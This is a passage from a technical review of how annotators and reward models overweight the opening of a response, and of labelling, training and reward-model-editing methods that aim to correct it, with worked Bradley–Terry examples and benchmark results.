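*ShallowDefend* (2026) also keeps training's changes near the start of the response, but has the model first write an assessment of the request and then a decision that determines the rest. Training changed the assessment most, especially close to the decision, and had little effect on the text after it. An early change can therefore involve more than a stock refusal.

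POET's largest reported gain is in safety. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the safer response won and tested them on 500 harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with POET for Mistral, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama 3. They say this is because safe and unsafe responses usually differ from the start.

That explanation fits both the concern about shallow training and the case for POET equally well. A model that had learned only to open with a refusal would score well on this test, which apparently let each model start its own responses. The result shows that POET makes refusals more common, but it doesn't show that the model would return to safe behaviour after a bad start. Equal length could also be part of the cause, which the safety comparison can't rule out because it didn't include SamPO.

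Xuan Qi and colleagues extend the warning beyond safety. Although their models did well with only half of each response, they caution that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. Their experiments don't test this, since the judge and the reward model could have the same biases as the annotators.

### Credit for writing and weight in judging

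Giving early tokens more weight in training is different from overweighting them in a judgment. A judge rates the finished response, while training assigns credit or blame to the choices that produced it, and an early choice can be responsible for later text. In Xiao and colleagues' solar panel example, the opening about moonbeams is responsible for the nonsense that follows. A judge can read every word carefully and still give a label from which the policy should mostly learn to open differently.

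Putting extra weight on early tokens only works when the opening caused what came later. In the pair about US presidential elections, a careful judge prefers the apology because the explanation gets the number of electors wrong. The explanation opens with a claim to have searched Google, but the same opening could have led to a correct explanation. The extra weight would mainly teach the model to apologise, when it would do better to learn the right number. POET could make this worse because it would cut the explanation to the length of the much shorter apology. That might remove the error, and training would then penalise the confident opening without including the error behind the judge's preference.

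Early weighting can therefore assign credit badly even when the labels are unbiased. If the labels are biased, the model can learn that bias whether or not training gives early tokens more weight. Suppose raters prefer a response that starts with "Sure!" 55% of the time over an otherwise identical one without it. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If a model originally used it in 10% of responses, it would use it in about 45% with $\beta = 0.1$ and almost all with $\beta = 0.01$. Training usually stops short of the optimal policy, but it can still make the model use a slightly preferred phrase much more often.

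Extra weight on early tokens probably makes it easier for a model to learn a habit of opening with a particular phrase. In a 400-token response, the first five tokens carry 1.25% of the weight in DPO and 9.6% in D²PO at $\gamma = 0.98$, nearly eight times as much. POET keeps every early token but discards some later ones, so it should have a similar but milder effect. SamPO shouldn't have this effect, because it drops tokens at random.

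No published experiment appears to have tested this. Researchers could plant a meaningless opening phrase in a known share of the winning responses, train separate copies of the same model with DPO, SamPO, POET and D²PO, and count how often each copy uses the phrase. They would need to match the effective $\beta$ across the methods, because a lower $\beta$ would also make the phrase more common.

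## Reducing the bias when labels are collected

Annotators can give the opening too much weight because they stop reading early, or because the first lines colour how they read the rest. A change to the labelling task may address only one of these causes. For example, making annotators read to the end won't help if a clumsy opening leads them to see a late caveat as evasive. Researchers have tried several such changes, mostly for other reasons, such as catching factual errors. These changes may also reduce the weight annotators give to openings, but no published study appears to have tested this.

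### Pairs that share an opening

The most direct approach is to give both responses the same opening. A model writes two separate continuations from it, and the annotator picks the better complete response. In the toy model from the first section, the lead on the opening, $d_o$, is then zero, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(w_c d_c)$$

and the weight on openings, $w_o$, no longer affects the label. In the election example, both responses might start by claiming to have searched Google, after which one gives 538 electors and the other 270. The claim would then be no reason to prefer either.

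The drawback is that these labels contain no information about which opening is better. Let $p$ be the shared opening and $c$ and $c'$ the two continuations. If a reward model adds any amount $h(x,p)$ that depends only on the prompt and the opening, the difference between the scores stays the same:

$$\big[r(x, p \oplus c) + h(x,p)\big] - \big[r(x, p \oplus c') + h(x,p)\big] = r(x, p \oplus c) - r(x, p \oplus c')$$

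The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore the same whatever $h$ is. A reward model trained only on such pairs could score every response that starts with "Sure!" far above every response that starts with an apology, and nothing in the data would correct it. DPO has the same problem, because the terms for the shared opening cancel in its loss. Developers would still need some ordinary pairs to teach a model how to start a response, and the model could also learn any bias in those labels. They could reduce that bias by paying for slow, careful annotation of the ordinary pairs only.

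The bias may also move to a later part of the response. A rater who sees the same first paragraph in both responses will probably skip to the first sentence that differs, and may judge by that one. Varying the point where the responses start to differ would at least keep raters from always giving extra weight to the same part.

Recent uses of shared-opening pairs have other aims and don't involve annotators. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a method for shortening a model's reasoning. The method takes partly finished reasoning, marks the shortest verified continuation as preferred over the original one, and computes the preference loss on the continuation alone. *BranPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents on long tasks. Branches from the same starting point get different rewards, which concentrates the training signal after the split.

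OpenAI tried something close to this for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which labellers rated several alternative next steps from the same partial solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers found this cumbersome, because the alternatives were often repetitive and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. They switched to rating complete solutions after about 40,000 labels, roughly 5% of the final dataset. Continuations in ordinary prose can differ more than the next step of a calculation, but two samples from the same model and opening will still often be close in quality. Discarding near-identical continuations before anyone reads them would save some of that effort. Sampling the continuations takes little compute, and labellers need to read the opening only once.

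### Judging a response piece by piece

Asking about each part of a response gives annotators a reason to read all of it, and may also stop a good first line from raising their opinion of the rest. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* had workers mark irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information in answers to factual questions, and trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. People rated the resulting language model better than one trained on ordinary preferences on 61 of 200 test questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. That difference could easily be chance. The gain was clearer in the reward models. The one for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time.

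Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, but workers compared four answers to each question in the preference task and worked on only one in the marking task. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer, though it gave more detail. The marking task also included writing a corrected version, so marking alone would have been quicker.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured the extra time more directly. Their annotators read two long answers based on a source document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. The authors suggest that careful comparison already takes most of the effort. If so, the increase could be much larger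 for annotators who normally skim.

The highlights were also used to create a new kind of pair. A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each new version was treated as better than the one before. Each pair shares the text before the edit, so most of these pairs also have a shared opening, although no annotator compared them. In human comparisons, a model trained on the edits had an Elo rating of 1634, while one trained on ordinary choices had 1465, a 169-point lead that corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

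In one comparison, training only on the edit to the first disliked passage in each answer gave a rating of 1525, while training on the same number of edits from anywhere in the sequence gave 1620. The gap was larger when a model judged the answers, 1435 to 1602. So feedback on later passages seems to add something that feedback on the first one doesn't. But the later edits had another advantage, because their winning versions already had the earlier problems fixed.

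CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training sometimes broke down badly on near-identical pairs, and they used a related loss instead.

Marks are a weak safeguard against prefix bias because an unmarked sentence may be either fine or unread. The 2023 reward models learned to treat every unmarked sentence as free of the type of error being marked, so if annotators skim the end of a response, the models learn to treat the errors there as correct. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't ask annotators to mark every fault, and their annotators hardly ever highlighted exactly the same passages, even though they agreed moderately well on which answer was better. Requiring a rating for every sentence would remove the ambiguity but cost more. An auditor could also check whether an annotator's marks thin out towards the end of a response faster than those of careful readers.

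OpenAI's labellers rated every step in order, but in the later phase they stopped at the first wrong one. Stopping there makes sense in mathematics, where an error usually spoils what follows. In ordinary prose, it would produce many more ratings for early sentences than for late ones.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes how responses are displayed instead. The interface breaks each response into short claims, prints the less relevant ones in lighter grey, and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can sort the claims by relevance, so the opening need not come first. A stock phrase such as "Sure!" contains no claim, so it would presumably be greyed out or left out.

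In an experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs from Anthropic's HH data with this interface and five with an ordinary one. They agreed with the original labels 66.3% of the time when shown the claims and 61.6% when not, and took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims. The study used only ten different conversations, all with responses of similar length. The bigger problem is using the original labels as the standard. If Anthropic's crowdworkers overweighted openings, an interface that removed the bias could lower agreement with their labels. Shi and colleagues also warn that the design doesn't suit judgments of tone or coherence, which annotators can lose sight of when they read isolated claims.

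### Making people read to the end

The simplest requirement to add is a minimum time before raters can submit a label. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice between two answers written by GPT-4, some with deliberate mistakes. Correct answers of about 100 words got an Elo rating of 1091 from the crowdworkers, and equally long answers with several major factual errors got 1025, which means the correct answer would win only about 59% of the time. Experts who judged a sample of the same pairs gave ratings of 1162 and 892, which means the correct answer would win about 83% of the time.

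The study had no group without the delay, so it can't show whether waiting helped. But 20 seconds was too short to ensure that annotators read much. At four words a second, they would get through only 80 of the 200 words in two such answers. A delay that grew with the length of the responses would be more sensible, although annotators could still spend it looking at something else.

Reading more might not have been enough either. The paper's example is a question about coping with stress. Near the start of its first sentence, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, so someone who read only the opening would have seen the problem. Some of the crowdworkers' leniency may have come from not thinking about what they read.

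A staged display would show each response one passage at a time and unlock the choice after the last passage. This should prevent early stopping better than a delay would, because people have to move through the text to finish. It could also overcorrect, since Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that people give more weight to later information when they update their judgment step by step. The display should not ask for a rating after each passage, because doing so could itself create a bias towards the opening.

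### Filtering by reading records

A developer can record how people read instead of controlling it, and keep only labels from those who read enough. Chang and colleagues required at least 90 seconds and three questions per conversation, and set thresholds for how much of the text each worker viewed. An automatic rule would have removed the 39 workers who fell below a threshold, but the researchers chose to remove only 24, who had done 9.4% of the tasks.

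Mouse records are cheaper than eye tracking, but Chang and colleagues found that the cursor followed the eyes closely only when people had to scroll. The correlation was weak for short responses, so a coverage filter for them would need blurred text or a similar technique.

The threshold is also hard to set. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, people dwelt on only about 55% of the words, so a rule requiring 90% would reject nearly everyone. A more workable rule would require the cursor to spend a minimum time in every paragraph of both responses. The minimum matters because some people in the study passed over a whole response too quickly to have read it.

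Dropping the labels that fail wastes the pay spent on them and also changes which pairs remain in the dataset. People have good reason to stop early when a response is obviously bad, so a filter removes many easy pairs and leaves a larger share of close calls. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points out of 100. These changes don't show that the new verdicts are right. Sending a failed pair to another annotator keeps it in the dataset but takes more work. If 70% of judgments pass, each accepted label takes about $1/0.7 = 1.43$ judgments, or 43% more work.

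Reading records can also help predict which response someone preferred, but better prediction does not improve the labels themselves. Chang and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 695 pairs. Models that saw only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, while a classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the pairs, including those they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

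A classifier that predicts an annotator's choice from reading time learns to reproduce that choice, including any bias in it. Suppose an annotator dislikes the first line of response B, stops reading there and picks A. The recorded reading time is long for A and almost zero for B, so the classifier correctly predicts A, even though the label depends on one line. The more people judge responses by their openings and stop reading the one they reject, the better reading time predicts their choices.

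Even leaving bias aside, the most accurate predictor didn't give the best training data. Chang and colleagues used predicted preferences to train eight small models by DPO. Predictions from the most accurate classifier, which used gaze data, raised the models' average quality score by 0.19 on a ten-point scale. Predictions from the classifier without gaze data, which was slightly less accurate at 63%, raised it by 0.35.

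### Checklists and written reasons

A checklist directs raters' attention to errors that can occur anywhere in a response. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers check responses for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and contradiction, and then rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group gave only the overall rating. For almost every kind of error, the first group's overall ratings correlated more closely with the error marks than the second group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist changed what people paid attention to.

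Part of that correlation could arise because the same group supplied both the ratings and the marks. Someone in the first group who disliked a response might rate it low and also tick more errors. Average ratings for each model changed by only 0.13 points at most. Checking for errors also raised the cost per pair from £0.30 to £0.60.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that a checklist protects against first impressions. Some responses were answers to a different prompt, included as an attention check. Crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as false and self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of a response early and then see errors that fit it.

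Confident writing had the opposite effect. When models were told to sound authoritative, crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of responses, while the researchers' own check of a smaller sample found them in 24.6%. For responses in a cautious tone, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The tone ran through the whole response, so nobody knows whether a confident first sentence alone would make crowdworkers miss a later error. If so, a checklist would record the bias in more detail without removing it.

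Many projects also ask annotators to explain their choice. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset covering general, coding and multilingual prompts, three to five annotators judge each pair, and each gives a reason in one or two sentences. The developers keep the three annotations that agree most with each other. This removes careless outliers, but if three annotators judged by the opening and two read to the end, it would remove the two careful annotations.

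Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators' written reasons show what they based their choices on. The study used choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps what someone chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from the HH data. After half of their choices, participants saw a response labeled as the one they had selected and were asked why it was better. For each person, four of these ten responses were ones they had rejected.

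Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Many defended the response they had not chosen. One person had picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants may have noticed and said nothing, perhaps taking it for a technical fault. 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task, and some of the reasons fitted the original choice and not the text on the screen. The study shows that people can write a plausible reason from whatever text is in front of them. It doesn't show that ordinary annotators' reasons are false, because they explain a choice they really made, usually with both responses still visible. Still, an annotator who chooses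 after one sentence and then has to justify the choice can look further down and cite the third paragraph. That reason would look like evidence of careful reading, even though the third paragraph had no effect on the label.

Asking for reasons before the choice would avoid this problem, and Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose. An annotator who has to name one strength and one weakness from the second half of each response must at least look there. This takes time, but developers could reserve the exercise for the pairs where it matters most. In another of Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that a reward model found hardest to separate nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the easiest 30% did much less harm. Developers could identify hard pairs by checking whether the first two annotators disagree, rather than relying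 on a reward model that may itself overweight openings.

### A small trial

The opening-swap design from the audit can compare several of these measures at once. Each prompt would have two openings that differ only in tone. One middle section and two closing sentences, which also differ only in tone, would replace the two continuations. Annotators would be randomly assigned to work with or without each of three measures: a staged display, a rating for every sentence, and written reasons before the choice. This would create eight groups, including one that does the ordinary task.

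Each measure is given to half of the annotators, so every judgment counts towards all three comparisons. A trial with 4,800 judgments, as many as in the audit, could therefore detect that a measure cuts the opening's effect by ten percentage points. Paying double to the half who rate every sentence would raise the cost from $1,440 to $2,160.

The closing sentences are included to detect overcorrection. A measure has worked if it reduces the effect of the opening's tone without increasing the effect of the ending's tone. The results would also help identify the cause of the bias. If the staged display removes most of the effect, annotators had mainly been stopping early. If it changes little but sentence ratings help, the opening had probably been affecting how they read the rest. It would be sensible to run the ordinary-task group first, because the trial is too small to show a reduction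 if tone shifts that group's choices by less than ten points.

Pairs of responses that share an opening need a separate test for bias, because their openings are identical. Researchers could vary the tone of the first sentence after the point where the responses diverge. If that sentence affects choices as much as the opening does in ordinary pairs, sharing the opening has only moved the bias to a later part of the response.

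## Reducing the bias when reward models are trained

Developers often can't collect preference labels again under better conditions, but they can still change the training pairs, the loss or the finished reward model. However, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response won, not which qualities decided the choice. Any correction therefore needs outside information, or an assumption, about how much the opening should count.

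### Randomising the openings

Kumar and colleagues showed that identity statements such as "I am a woman." change reward models' preferences, and they also tried to train this effect away. They made three extra copies of each training pair, put randomly chosen identity openings in front of the two responses, and kept the original label. They trained Llama 2 7B on the enlarged dataset. The method assumes that adding these openings doesn't change which response people would prefer.

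The loss function shows why this should work. Suppose the winner leads by $m$ and the reward model gives one opening an advantage of $\delta$ over another. Random assignment puts the favoured opening on the winner half the time and on the loser half the time, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m+\delta) - \log\sigma(m-\delta)\big]$$

The loss is smallest at $\delta = 0$. With $m = 1$, the loss is 0.31 if the model scores both openings equally and 0.41 if it scores one of them higher by 1.

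Cross-influence, the change in accuracy when the two responses get different openings, fell substantially. Accuracy without added openings stayed close to that of the ordinary reward model. The training also partly reduced the effect of statements that the model hadn't seen. A model trained with statements about race was much less affected by statements about gender than an ordinary model was, though more affected than one trained with gender statements. The same was true of a model trained with gender statements and tested on statements about race. But all these statements start with "I am", so the result doesn't show that the training would help with openings such as "Sure!" or a compliment.

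The retrained models treated the different identity statements almost equally, but they clearly preferred responses without one. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise unnecessary text. That may be right, since an irrelevant sentence delays the answer and deserves a small penalty. Alternatively, the random draws may rarely or never have compared a statement with no statement, in which case the loss would have done little to control that preference.

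Adding the unwanted feature to only one side is riskier. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that finds superficial features a reward model responds to, adds one to the rejected response, and fine-tunes the model on the result with the label unchanged. If the feature changes a response's score by $\delta$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m-\delta)$, where $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score before the feature is added. The loss keeps falling as $\delta$ becomes more negative. With $m = 1$, lowering $\delta$ from 0 to $-1$ reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. The model can therefore go from rewarding "Sure!" to penalizing it, which random assignment to both sides would discourage.

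The same approach could work with openings that chatbots actually write. A developer would replace the opening pleasantry in each of the two responses with a random choice from a pool that includes "Sure!", a restatement of the question, and no opening. The developer could reasonably keep the label because none of the replacements affects the answer.

Keeping the original label after swapping the openings isn't reasonable when the opening helped decide that label for a good reason. Suppose one response correctly opens by saying that two medicines are dangerous together, and the other opens by calling them safe. Swapping these sentences swaps the answers, so the old label may now mark the worse response as the winner. If the continuations are equally good and one response won because its first sentence was clearer, the swap should reverse the label. Developers should collect new labels for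 swaps that change the substance and, as in the audit, drop incoherent combinations.

Random openings also can't correct a label that was already wrong. If an annotator chose a response for its cheerful first line even though its continuation was worse, the augmented pairs teach the model that the worse continuation is better. Over many pairs, such errors should partly cancel out, but they still weaken the training signal.

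Developers can also change how much each existing pair counts in training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does this for surface cues that, like openings, predict the winner in the training data. The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. It then calculates the weights that should produce the desired change and retrains the model with them. To use it for openings, a developer would need a benchmark of pairs with misleading openings, judged by careful readers. The method might then give more weight to training pairs in which the preferred response started badly, but some of those pairs will have wrong labels.

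### Subtracting what the opening predicts

A developer can also train a small model to predict the label from the openings alone, and then train the reward model to explain the rest. Let $\Delta b$ be the lead that the frozen opening-only model gives to response A, and $\Delta r$ the lead from the new reward model, which reads both responses in full. Training fits

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta r + \lambda\,\Delta b)$$

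where $\lambda$ sets how much of the opening-only prediction to use. The developer then discards $b$ and keeps $r$. The hope is that $b$ has absorbed the bias. Unfortunately, it also absorbs everything useful that an opening reveals.

Take a question about two medicines. Response A opens with the correct answer and leads by $d_o = 2$ on the opening, but its continuation is slightly thinner, so $d_c = -0.5$. A full reader gives A a total lead of 1.5 and chooses it 82% of the time. Suppose that, across the dataset, each point of lead on the opening predicts another half point on the continuation, as in the earlier example of annotators who read only the openings. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the opening-only model outputs the expected total lead, which is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new reward model learns

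$$\Delta r = 1.5 - 3 = -1.5$$

and gives A only an 18% chance of winning. It has learned to penalise A for having a continuation that is worse than its good opening would suggest.

Suppose the labels came from a biased judge who gives the opening three times as much weight. The lead behind the label is $3 \times 2 - 0.5 = 5.5$ and the opening-only model predicts $3.5 \times 2 = 7$, so $\Delta r$ is again −1.5. Full subtraction therefore produces the same reward model whether or not the labels were biased.

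A smaller $\lambda$ can remove just the excess. For the biased judge, $\lambda = 0.57$ gives $5.5 - 0.57 \times 7 \approx 1.5$, which matches the full reader. For the unbiased judge, the right value is 0. The developer can't tell which value is right from the training loss, because $r$ also takes the opening as input and can compensate for any $\lambda$. The developer needs labels from careful readers to set $\lambda$.

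Subtraction also makes the reward model learn most, early in training, from pairs in which the opening favours the loser. When $\Delta r$ is still near zero and $\lambda$ is set to 1, a pair contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.1 if the opening-only model gives the winner a 90% chance, and 0.9 if it gives the loser a 90% chance. Some of the pairs with the larger gradient are valuable examples of misleading openings, but others are labelling mistakes, which then have nine times as much influence as the pairs that the openings predict well.

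Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on openings. The closest evidence is on response length. Shinoda and colleagues tested two corrections that adjust a trained reward model's scores for length. One subtracts 0.001 per character, and the other estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts that. They used the benchmark RM-Bench, where the better response has the more attractive style in the Easy part and the worse response has it in the Hard part. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the CIRM rows show their own method, which edits the reward model internally.

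| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, no correction | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, estimated length effect removed | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM, no correction | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty per character | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
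| GRM, estimated length effect removed | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Removing the estimated length effect from FsfairX raised its Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered its Easy accuracy by 29, and overall accuracy barely changed. The correction mostly replaced a preference for attractive style with a preference against it. Hard accuracy alone would therefore make the correction look much more successful than it was.

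### Editing a trained reward model

Three recent methods edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it, but none has been tested for its effect on how much weight the model gives to the opening of a response.

CIRM changes individual neurons, the units whose activations make up a model's internal state. On 500 RewardBench examples, Shinoda and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlated with five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median activation for every response. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

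In the example about autumn leaves, the edit put the correct explanation ahead of the one that invents a hormone, but by only 0.06 points. The effect on benchmarks was small too. On RewardBench pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%. These percentages fit a set of 97 pairs, so the gain was one pair.

The results were better when Shinoda and colleagues used the edited models to label data for DPO. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. The FsfairX gain is about one standard error. It is also hard to attribute to less biased labels, because the edited model chose the longer response just as often as before, and the one with more exclamation marks slightly more often.

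Mechanistic reward shaping, the method in *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction from the reward model's final internal state $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers average this state over examples with a feature and over examples without it, and take the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then subtract the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

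With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along that direction can affect the score. The researchers tested length, expressions of uncertainty, stated confidence and position on five reward models. Position means where the correct option appears in a list of choices in the prompt, not where a sentence appears in the response.

The uncertainty test is the closest to swapping a response's opening. It compares "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the edit, each model's penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%.

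That is an impressive correction for one kind of opening. But hedging indicates how far to trust an answer, so the right penalty may not be zero. The edit also targets hedging anywhere in a response, so the test doesn't show whether the model now gives less weight to first sentences in general.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward head, the list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that turns the internal state into a score. This is less different from mechanistic reward shaping than it sounds. When the score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$,

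$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big[\mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\mathbf{p}\big] = \big[\mathbf{w} - \alpha(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})\mathbf{p}\big]\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

so removing a direction from the state is the same as removing it from the head. The main differences are in how BiasReducer finds its directions and chooses its edits. It learns a direction for each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It sets the strength of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs stays within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, it picks the edits that matter most from the responses and their scores, without using the labels.

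The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. These gains of 8.3, 6.9 and 18.0 points were larger than those from two retraining methods. Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs, which is similar to augmentation, gained 2.0, 3.5 and 4.2 points, and fine-tuning with an adapted version of the existing method RRM gained 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8 points.

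The 18-point gain calls for some caution because Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The gain therefore shows that the edit weakened a preference for length and formatting, but not that the model now gives them the right weight. Liu and colleagues do have some evidence from further training. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B both wrote less padding when trained with the edited reward model. Qwen3-4B's rated quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, while Llama's stayed about the same.

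An edit to correct the weight of openings would need a direction for the opening's quality. Suppose a reward model gives the opening a weight of 1.4 and the continuation 0.6, as in the regression example from the audit. Removing the whole direction would reduce the opening's weight to 0, while removing 57% of it would leave both weights at about 0.6. This works only if the model represents the opening's quality separately from the quality of the rest, which seems doubtful because the two are usually correlated. *One Bias After Another* reports a similar problem with sycophancy, where the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

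### Scoring segments separately

A reward model that scores each part of a response separately makes the weights visible. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) takes a sentence's score to be the change in the running score when that sentence is added. With just an opening and a continuation, let $R_0$ be the score for the prompt alone, $R_1$ the score after the opening, and $R_2$ the score after the whole response. The total is

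$$r = w_o\,(R_1 - R_0) + w_c\,(R_2 - R_1)$$

If the weights are equal, $R_1$ cancels and the result is an ordinary reward model. Splitting the response therefore does nothing by itself. If the continuation has a weight of 1 and the opening a smaller one, the formula becomes

$$r = R_2 - (1-w_o)\,R_1 - w_o R_0$$

$R_0$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison. This leaves the ordinary score minus a share of the opening's score, which is a form of shortcut subtraction. For the biased judge in the medicines example, a weight of 0.43 on the opening has the same effect as $\lambda = 0.57$, provided that $R_1$ forecasts the final score well.

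Ordinary reward models often score unfinished text badly, so the method depends on training $R_1$ properly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* gives an example of sensible running scores. The response answered a question about the capital of Italy with "Rome", and its score dipped when it continued with "also known as". The score partly recovered when the correct nickname, "The Eternal City", followed. Ending with "The City of Love" instead gave the response a lower score than "Rome" alone.

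The sentence-level model learns both its sentence weights and its scores from the same preference labels. It beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, but nothing in that training would stop it from learning annotators' habits. Its design might even favour endings, because it is meant to give a sentence more weight when the text up to and including that sentence is close in meaning to the full response, and at the last sentence the two are identical.

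Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, average the scores of shorter segments instead. A new segment starts wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. These predictions are usually less certain near the start of a response, so the opening may contain more segments per word and, because segments are weighted equally, get more weight.

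Yin and colleagues also adjust the scores for position before using them in reinforcement learning, by subtracting the average score at each relative position and dividing by the standard deviation there. With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 31.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.6% without any adjustment and 27.1% with an ordinary reward model. Scoring whole sentences gave 25.6%, so the choice of segment matters. The adjustment could reduce prefix bias if the bias makes scores vary too much near the start. But it would also shrink that variation if openings really did differ more in quality, so researchers still have to judge how much openings should count.

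Labels from people who have read both responses to the end could supply that judgment. A developer would first train the segment scorer on the large ordinary dataset and freeze it, then use logistic regression on a smaller set of these careful labels to estimate the weights $w_o$ and $w_c$. Freezing is essential because a scorer that is still learning could triple its opening scores and cancel a weight of one third. Fitting separate weights for mathematics and for quick factual questions would be sensible.

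A simple check is to repeat the regression on new careful labels, with the chosen weights applied to the scores. Both segments should get about the same coefficient. If the opening still gets a lower one, the correction was too weak.

Direct labels for each segment would make this easier, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human preferences between segments are hard to collect and suggests rating each segment instead. Even with good ratings, the reward model processes the opening before it scores the continuation, so a confident first line can still raise the later scores, much as Asch's first adjectives influenced how people interpreted the rest of the list. Developers can test for this by swapping two equally informative openings and checking whether $R_2 - R_1$ changes.

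Training could also change the reward model's attention directly. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the loss that rewards attention to relevant parts of the prompt. A similar term could reward attention to the text after the opening, although attention weights alone don't determine how much the opening affects the score.

### Checking a correction

Whatever method the developer uses, the first check is to swap the openings of responses, using phrases kept out of training. A model that has learned to ignore "Sure!" may still react to "Great question!" The check should measure how much the score changes relative to the usual gap between two responses, as well as which version wins. The change should be close to zero for openings that add nothing. Openings that differ in quality should affect the score as much as they affect careful readers, because a correction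 that removes this effect also removes useful information.

Accuracy on carefully read pairs should stay the same or improve. If the old and new models disagree on 10% of 1,000 such pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point, so the check could detect a loss of three points. *One Bias After Another* used a looser standard, accepting any edit that probably lowered the RewardBench 2 score by less than five points. Five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, which is a large loss to accept for correcting a mild bias.

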